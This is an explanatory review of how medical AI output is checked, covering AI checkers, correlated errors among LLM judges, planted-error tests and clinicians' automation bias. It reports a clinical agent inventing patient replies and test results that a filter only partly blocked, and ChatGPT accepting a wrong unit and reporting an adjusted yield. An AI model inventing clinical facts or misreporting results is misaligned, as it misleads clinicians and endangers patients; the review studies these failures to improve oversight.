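In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can grade medical texts such as radiology summaries and translated hospital notes. Each model compared a text with its source and chose one of four risk levels. Texts at the top two levels counted as unsafe to use without a physician's review. To get enough bad examples, the researchers had a model write 840 texts and told it how serious the errors in each should be, if any. Twelve physicians graded the texts without knowing about these instructions.

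In one example, a radiologist found no sign of pneumonia, but the generated summary read "Suggestive of pneumonia". A physician graded the error as high risk, while a language model graded it as low risk.

The researchers also developed a training method, MedVAL, that needs no grades from physicians. One model writes texts with errors of a stated severity, and another model grades them. The checker then trains on the examples where the two closely agree. Across five models, training raised the average F1 for spotting unsafe texts from 66% to 83%. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Most of the rise came from one small model, whose F1 went from 15% to 81%. About 56% of the texts were unsafe, so a program that flagged every text would have scored about 71%.

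Sensitivity and specificity are more informative here. GPT-4o, the strongest model before training, caught 83.5% of the unsafe texts and cleared 86.1% of the safe ones. After training, it cleared more of the safe texts (90.6%) but caught fewer of the unsafe ones (79.2%). If 5% of the texts in routine use were unsafe, only about one in four texts flagged by the original version would actually be unsafe.

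Several physicians graded 90 texts, and GPT-4o matched their majority grade about as well as a single physician did. Choosing the exact risk level was still hard, and the best model's F1 across the four levels was 59%.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single grade doesn't show which sentence is wrong. VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested on hospital summaries, checks each statement separately:

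1. A language model splits the summary into single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease."
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way and stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the tests.
4. The language model compares the claim with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

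One summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. It rejected the claim that doctors had put in a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the nurses had noted that the tube was for a procedure.

The full test used 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became final. If all three disagreed, the final label came from further review. The table covers the summaries that a language model wrote.

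| | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. The comparison favours VeriFact, though, because a majority label reduces the effect of individual clinicians' mistakes, and a clinician would probably agree with the majority more often than with one colleague. VeriFact's figures also come from the best of many settings.

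Most of the statements were true, which makes high agreement easier to reach. When at least one clinician had labelled a claim "not supported", the clinicians agreed with each other only 34% of the time. The reference standard is therefore weakest for the statements that are most important to catch. VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by doctors, with about 79% agreement even when the two negative labels were counted as one. Doctors often know things about a patient that aren't in the available notes.

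VeriFact treats the record as true, so an old misdiagnosis in the notes can support a false claim. It also can't find omissions.

Fox and colleagues measured how well AI checkers detect omissions. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single error and the other was correct. They asked a language model to judge the notes against the consultation transcript, using eight versions of the instructions. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model ranked the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the version. When the error was an omission, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Asking eight times and combining the answers barely helped.

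Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. One version of this method detected only 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct notes. Another detected only 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI products.

### Requirements for a diagnosis

A diagnosis can be premature even if every statement behind it is true. Before a system diagnoses a blood clot in the lung, for example, it should request the scan that would confirm one and consider other causes of breathlessness. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) describes a checker that keeps a profile of such requirements for each disease. A language model extracted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease, and physicians reviewed them.

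VeriDx marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A test that nobody has done yet counts as unresolved, not as negative. The system can then make limited changes to the answer, such as adding a missing test or postponing the final diagnosis. It may remove a diagnosis only if the evidence contradicts it.

Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on GPT-5.5's answers to 188 real respiratory cases, revealing each case's information in three stages. They scored the answers with the disease profiles, without them, and with profiles that specialists had written.

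| | No profiles | Extracted profiles | Specialists' profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the diagnosis | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Choosing tests | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Treatment plan | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The profiles helped most with the intermediate steps, where the earlier audit of staged cases found unsafe decisions even when the diagnosis was correct. But the scores measure the quality of the revised answers, not how often VeriDx overlooks a mistake. VeriDx relies on a language model to read the reasoning and decide whether it meets each requirement, so an early misreading can make later checks wrong. Nobody has yet tested it outside respiratory medicine.

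### Blocking invented symptoms and test results

An agent that questions a patient can invent the answers. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, for which they ran OpenManus, an open-source agent system, on Meta's Llama-4. In 214 simulated consultations based on exam questions, the agent sometimes assumed a reply the patient had never given or a test result it had never requested. A separate step, also using Llama-4, filtered the agent's words before they reached the patient. The researchers then read the agent's reasoning and the conversations to see which inventions had got through the filter.

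They also tested two improved versions. One had instructions and examples that cast the agent as a physician's assistant and discouraged it from making things up. The other also encouraged it to use tools such as web search.

| | Inventions | Blocked | Not blocked | Consultations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 728 | 532 (73%) | 196 | 149 (69.6%) |
| Assistant instructions | 512 | 399 (78%) | 113 | 93 (43.5%) |
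| Assistant instructions and tools | 461 | 367 (80%) | 94 | 77 (36.0%) |

The original filter blocked nearly three-quarters of the inventions, but the agent invented so much that about 70% of the consultations were still affected. If a consultation contains three inventions and the filter has a 73% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all three is only 0.73³, or 39%. Later versions improved mostly because the agent invented less, while the filter improved only slightly. Results on 200 hospital cases were similar, with 69% of consultations affected at first and 30% and 33.5% with the improved versions.

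Liu and colleagues say the unblocked inventions had an impact on the diagnosis, by which they mean only that the agent treated the invention as a fact when talking to the patient. Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in the affected consultations. The researchers suggest that some inventions may have led the agent to gather more information.

### Scale and attention

The main argument for AI checkers is that people don't have time to check everything. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or about two and a half minutes for each judgement. Few hospitals could spend that much time on every claim in every summary.

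A language model can read the same notes many times. For *One note in three* (2026), Claude Opus 5 searched 565 notes from three commercial note-writing products. It made eleven passes, each looking for one known kind of error, and a twelfth for anything else. The passes produced 13,678 possible errors, so a clinician given the raw list would have had about 24 to examine per note. After filtering and verification, 618 remained. Many of these were repeats, and the researchers estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

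A program also doesn't get tired, so the last note of the day gets the same treatment as the first. Its verdicts still vary somewhat. In Fox's tests, repeated runs on the same note gave the same verdict 93% of the time.

### Errors that both systems share

A checker is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the errors it can detect and also flags 5% of the correct outputs. In the right-hand column, half the errors are undetectable to the checker, perhaps because both systems learned the same false fact.

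| | All errors detectable | Half undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Caught | 400 | 200 |
| Missed | 100 (1% of outputs) | 300 (3% of outputs) |
| False alarms | 475 | 475 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 54% | 70% |

Adding a second checker that also catches 80% would reduce the missed errors from 100 to 20 if the two checkers' misses were independent. If all three systems share the same blind spot, it would reduce them only from 300 to 260. In both cases, the second checker could also add false alarms.

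Language models share many errors, although the best measurements come from general tasks rather than medicine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than the marking model scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct.

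Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of AI judges provides. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, they use

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In one set of tests, AI models acted as judges and had to say which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, the correlation was 0.56. These three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their individual average of 92%. Some of these shared errors could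 be mistakes in the answer key, which would mark every judge that answered correctly as wrong.

Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence but not always better decisions. A group of six leading models and five small ones gave as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared errors and choose a voting method.

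A hospital that uses the same model to write and check should expect at least as much overlap. VeriFact's tests used Llama 3.1 for both tasks, and the consultation agent used Llama-4 for both.

### Testing a checker with planted errors

One way to test a checker is to take material that experts have verified, plant an error in a copy, and see how the checker handles both versions. Lavinda (2026) tried this on ChatGPT in *Known Good, Known Bad*, posing as a student who wanted feedback on a chemistry lab report. The test used one verified report and five altered versions, each with one intended error. In each conversation, Lavinda first asked for an ordinary evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line audit.

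ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first and all five after the second message, and the audit found nothing further. One of the two errors ChatGPT missed at first was an amount given as 2.75 litres instead of the 2.75 millilitres in the verified report. ChatGPT accepted the amount, adjusted the rest of the calculation to fit, and reported a believable yield of 51.2%. After the second message it recognised that the unit was wrong but still reported 51.2% instead of the correct 55.5%. A test should therefore score detection and correction separately.

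ChatGPT had the opposite problem with the verified report. After the hint that something was wrong, it raised speculative doubts about the report, though it kept the correct yield. Lavinda ran each conversation only once and scored the answers alone, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such errors happen. The pilot also can't separate the effect of the hint from that of the request to look again, because the second message contained both.

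The litres example shows how a wrong fact can pass when the text around it makes sense. Lavinda cites a larger medical study in which Omar and colleagues planted a made-up detail in patient descriptions. With default instructions, language models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50% to 83% of their answers. *BLUEmed* (2026) warns that checkers can also miss a swapped medical term when the sentence still reads smoothly.

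A test of a checker must include correct notes as well as wrong ones, because a checker can catch nearly every error by flagging nearly everything. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, showing them one note at a time. A model succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the wrong note and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that.

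Gemma 3-4B, a small model, flagged 94% of the wrong notes but cleared only 7% of the correct ones. On one test set, it ranked among the top three models by F1 but was right on fewer than 6% of the pairs of wrong and corrected notes. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model tested, was right on 42% of those pairs. Many models quoted the sentence that contained the error but also flagged the corrected sentence. The models had no source document to compare with the notes, which made the task harder than checking a summary against a record.

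Material treated as verified can also contain errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a checker flagged unsupported critical claims in 9 of 250 reference notes, including a drug that nobody had mentioned in the consultation. Planting an omission is also difficult. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove a fact completely from a note, and 55 attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

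Small tests can make a checker look perfect. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes-screening system made of several AI agents, caught all 12 planted errors in a test of its rule-based checks and flagged none of 12 correct reports. With only 12 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper bound). The paper says the test doesn't establish reliability in clinical use.

Even a large test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In the worked example, the checker would catch 80% of errors in a test that used only detectable ones, even if it caught only 40% in practice. Fox and colleagues also tried their checkers on 261 real notes from commercial products. None of the alarm thresholds from the planted-error test transferred to these notes, so a hospital would have to set its own using notes that its staff had checked.

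## Do clinicians notice when an automated result is wrong?

Many hospitals rely on a clinician to catch the errors that other checks miss. Unlike an AI checker, a clinician can examine the patient and may know things that nobody wrote in the record. But clinicians can come to depend on the system they are supposed to check. This automation bias might lead a doctor to act on a wrong diagnosis that the software suggests, or to overlook a tumour that the software didn't mark.

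A doctor who agrees with a wrong automated result might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't prove bias. Suppose doctors misread 20% of a set of scans when they work alone and 50% when they first see a wrong result. The wrong results account for 30 percentage points of the error rate, and the other 20 are ordinary mistakes. An experiment can separate these two causes only if it also measures how doctors perform without the software.

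### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, which states how suspicious the findings are, after seeing a category suggested by a supposed AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category significantly less often when the suggestion was wrong, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

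Wrong results may also affect where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly called a cancer negative. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so some readers probably never examined the tumour closely enough to disagree with the software.

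### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

In those experiments, the radiologists only had to assess images. Qazi and colleagues tested broader diagnostic reasoning in a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six. Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed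 next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The table gives the results.

| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The second group's figures include the three cases with correct recommendations. If its physicians did as well on those as the first group did, they ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, so the effect was probably larger among those who read the recommendations.

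Every participant had taken the training, so the trial shows that wrong recommendations can mislead trained physicians, but it does not show whether the training reduced the effect. The trial also had no group working without GPT-4o.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. A mistaken note from a colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. We can't tell from the trial, because nobody in it received the same errors from another source. If they are right, the trial measured how easily wrong information misleads doctors rather than a special deference to machines.

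### A system that gets worse

A system that has worked well for months can start to fail, for example after a technical fault or a change in its input data. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure with recordings of heart sounds. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians.

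Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had actually set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Each recording came with a picture of the sound, and in the last block the researchers swapped in pictures from other recordings as a further clue that something was wrong.

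Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Researchers call this procedure cognitive forcing and hope it keeps doctors thinking for themselves.

Participants' average accuracy after seeing the recommendations fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with a wrong recommendation 42% of the time.

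Over the whole experiment, participants who judged first did about as well as the other group. In the last block, however, they were right only 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 65% for the other group.

Among those who judged first, initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, even though this group was also given mismatched sounds and pictures in the last block. This suggests that the recommendations caused most of the decline. Schlicker and colleagues are more cautious and say they can't fully separate the effects of the wrong recommendations from those of the mismatched pictures.

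After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

One reason may be that doctors sometimes make mistakes themselves, so disagreeing with the AI is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone reads 80% of recordings correctly, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often the two would disagree.

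| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96%, as advertised | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

With an AI as good as advertised, the doctor would disagree about two recordings in ten, usually because the doctor was wrong. When the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, the doctor would disagree about roughly two more, which could easily be due to chance or tiredness. Chance or tiredness is less likely to explain eight disagreements in ten, but most participants did not report a fault even after the last block.

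Participants who made their own judgement first lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% made participants doubt their own judgement rather than the AI.

### Two definitions of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. One requires the doctor and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do at least as well as the doctor alone.

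In the first block, participants failed the first test because they were right 81% of the time, while accepting every recommendation would have given 90%. Even if they never caught the AI's one error in that block, they must have rejected about one in ten of its correct recommendations. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done without it, so no block met both definitions.

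The right definition depends on the decision a hospital faces. One that already uses an accurate system needs the first definition, because it wants to know whether review adds anything, while one deciding whether to buy a system needs the second, because the alternative is doctors working alone.

### Errors in generated text

A doctor who doubts a recommendation about a heart sound can replay the recording, but checking a generated text can take much longer. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the work into three steps. The physician checks that the sources exist and contain what the text claims, that the text interprets them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is fairly quick, but the last may require the physician to redo most of the reasoning, which would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

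A summary of a patient's record poses the same problem. Doctors already spend more than five minutes reviewing one patient's chart, according to research that Kahl and colleagues cite, and fully checking the summary would mean reading the chart anyway. Some errors can't be detected without the chart because the wrong result looks as normal as the right one. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer found a summary that reported a positive HINTS exam, a test of eye movements in dizzy patients, when the result was negative.

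Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and more experienced doctors might have found more.

If a system produces 1,000 outputs and 30 of them contain a hallucination, reviewers who catch 16% of these errors would find about five and leave 25 in use, lowering the error rate from 3% to 2.5%. A system that made a fifth fewer errors would leave 24 in use without any review.

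*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a paediatric emergency department in which doctors caught far more of some types of error than others. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that either staff assembled from templates or a language model drafted for a doctor to review. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

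The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor may therefore edit a draft and still leave errors in it. A doctor who has just seen a child may recognise an invented statement at once, because it describes something that didn't happen. A wrong expansion can be harder to notice because it can fit naturally into the sentence. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

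None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper bound).

### Missing information

Like AI checkers, clinicians may find omissions harder to notice than inventions. *One note in three* gives examples from commercial note-writing products. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies, got an answer and prescribed a drug, but the note did not mention allergies. In another, the clinician told the patient that the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis. A clinician who signs the note straight away might remember what is missing, but another doctor who reads it a month later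 has no way to know.

There is little evidence that clinicians miss more omissions than hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues write that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they didn't measure this. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Trouble detecting omissions may therefore be mainly a weakness of AI checkers.

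Clinicians miss many omissions in summaries even when they are looking for them. For *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared summaries with their source documents and highlighted important information that was missing. Without software to help them, they found 50.4% of the omissions in the researchers' reference labels. A busy doctor who is only signing off a summary might find fewer.

Omissions can also outnumber the other errors that remain simply because they were more common to begin with. In three audits of AI-written notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

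Results from a pilot at Stanford were more reassuring. Eleven hospital doctors received AI-drafted summaries for ten weeks and gave safety feedback on 100 of them. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the researchers wrote that doctors could identify the omissions during review. But the figures include only omissions that the doctors noticed, so they can't show how many were missed.

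Overall ratings can also fail to reflect faults that clinicians noticed. In Kahl's study, physicians gave 133 of 208 summaries a positive rating, but their written comments described problems with some of those 133.

The next table applies the measured catch rates to the 30 wrong outputs from the earlier example, assuming one error in each.

| Type of error and reviewer | Share caught | Caught | Left in use |
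|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, junior clinicians in simulations | 16% | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong abbreviations, emergency doctors | 27% | 8 | 22 |
| Omissions, clinicians asked to look for them | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Unsupported additions, emergency doctors | 82% | 25 | 5 |

The studies used different systems, tasks and reviewers, so the order of their catch rates is only a rough guide. But the rates vary enough that a hospital can't assume clinicians will catch every kind of error equally often.

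### When the AI is right and the doctor is wrong

Doctors can also trust a system too little. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, studied the diagnosis of a narrowed aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. Cardiologists judge its severity mainly from two ultrasound measurements, the size of the valve opening and the pressure difference across it. In some severe cases, the opening is small but the pressure difference is low, often because little blood passes through with each heartbeat. Doctors often underdiagnose these cases.

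Five cardiologists each read 200 heart scans twice, once with the AI's result and once without it. Half of the scans showed severe narrowing, and the AI flagged all 100 of these.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases found | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Severe cases found, high pressure difference | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Severe cases found, low pressure difference | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Reading time per scan | 6.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

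Even with a correct result from the AI, the five cardiologists missed 16% of the severe cases, and their small improvement could have been due to chance. Most of the errors were in cases with a low pressure difference, where the cardiologists most needed help. None of them consistently accepted the AI's result, and those who accepted it more often generally improved more. All five read the scans faster with the AI.

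The cardiologists had some reason to be cautious, because they had never used the AI before the study and it flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases as probably severe. Playford and colleagues note that these 18 patients had signs of heart damage and might benefit from prompt review, but a cardiologist who saw several such flags could reasonably have started to doubt the others.

Two of the study's authors list the company Echo IQ among their affiliations, and the research team developed the AI. When the researchers left out one cardiologist whose accuracy had not improved, the overall gain in accuracy became statistically significant. They chose to do this after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that the AI helped the other four.

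Physicians have also failed to benefit from a language model that outperformed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%.

Editing can make a generated text slightly worse. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, the AI's drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, and the notes that physicians produced with AI help scored 4.23, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. Both scored higher than the notes physicians wrote without AI, which scored 4.03.

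Simply telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Doctors need to know which results to doubt, and they have to guess if the system doesn't show how uncertain its results are.

### From experiments to routine care

The experiments contained far more errors than most hospitals would tolerate. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, and in Schlicker's last block all of them were. With fewer errors, researchers would have to test a very large number of doctors, but such high error rates make the average results a poor guide to routine care.

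In Qazi's trial, physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases when the recommendations were unchanged, and in roughly 62% when a recommendation contained an error. If only 3% of recommendations were wrong and physicians responded to each in the same way, they would be right in 0.97 × 90.5% + 0.03 × 62%, or about 90% of cases. The average would hardly fall, but physicians would still be right for only about 62% of the patients affected by a wrong recommendation.

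Doctors may check less carefully when errors are rare. Study participants who see several obvious mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, while a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct results may stop checking. Schlicker and colleagues also expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make errors harder to catch in practice.

Other differences could make real doctors better at catching errors. Schlicker's participants knew only the patient's age group and sex, and where on the chest the recording was made. In a clinic, they could have examined the patient or asked about symptoms. Doctors may also take more care when a mistake could harm a real patient. The share of errors caught in a simulation could therefore be higher or lower than in practice.

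Short experiments also can't show how doctors' skills change over years. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after doctors began to use AI routinely. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused this, doctors who rely on such a system may gradually become less able to notice what it misses. But the study only compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may have caused the drop.

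Automation bias can also exist in a system that improves care overall. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, but some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI missed them. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

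A hospital can partly measure whether doctors notice an AI's errors by comparing its unedited drafts with the final records, as Yesil recommends. Someone must first identify the errors in the drafts, and the comparison then shows which ones doctors left in.

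## What makes human review more effective?

To catch an error, a reviewer needs some sign that the result is wrong, enough knowledge to recognise that sign, and the time and authority to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed review can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Developers have tried to help by adding explanations, citations and warnings to AI results. Hospitals have also changed how they divide the work between people and software.

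### Explanations

An explanation lets a doctor compare the stated reasons for a result with what is known about the patient. But a convincing explanation can make a wrong result easier to accept.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

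| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The step-by-step format still did best after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

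Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, so the experiment is stronger evidence against showing a list of five diagnoses than for showing the reasoning. The researchers suggest that doctors may take the five options for a complete set and stop considering others.

AI explanations can affect experts and beginners differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested both groups. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

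| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The overall gain was positive because the AI was right 10 times out of 12: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7. If the effects stayed the same and the AI were right only 61% of the time, the gains and losses would cancel out.

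In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Working alone, they put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. However, their accuracy had little room to fall, because a physician who would have been wrong anyway can follow a wrong prediction without becoming less accurate.

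Results from medical students are better evidence that experience matters. The students did the same task as the physicians, and a larger share of the students were right only when the AI was right. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, but a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

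Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points, compared with 18 when they also had a written explanation, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

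Even correct explanations may not help beginners. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students given misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

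### Judging the case first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Among physicians who received written explanations, those who saw the AI's answer first were 19 percentage points more likely to be right only when the AI was right. But final accuracy was about the same in either order. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, making their own judgment first did not protect participants from a failing system.

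Doctors can also change a diagnosis after committing to it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five cases each. They diagnosed each case first on their own, then after seeing ten suggestions from a language model, and again after reading its reasoning. Less experienced doctors became more accurate, but specialists did not significantly improve. When the ten suggestions left out the right disease, accuracy often stayed the same or fell.

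Seeing a computer's suggestion early can also help doctors. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect if they saw them afterwards. Asking doctors to judge first may therefore protect them from some wrong suggestions but also make them slower to accept some right ones.

### Citations

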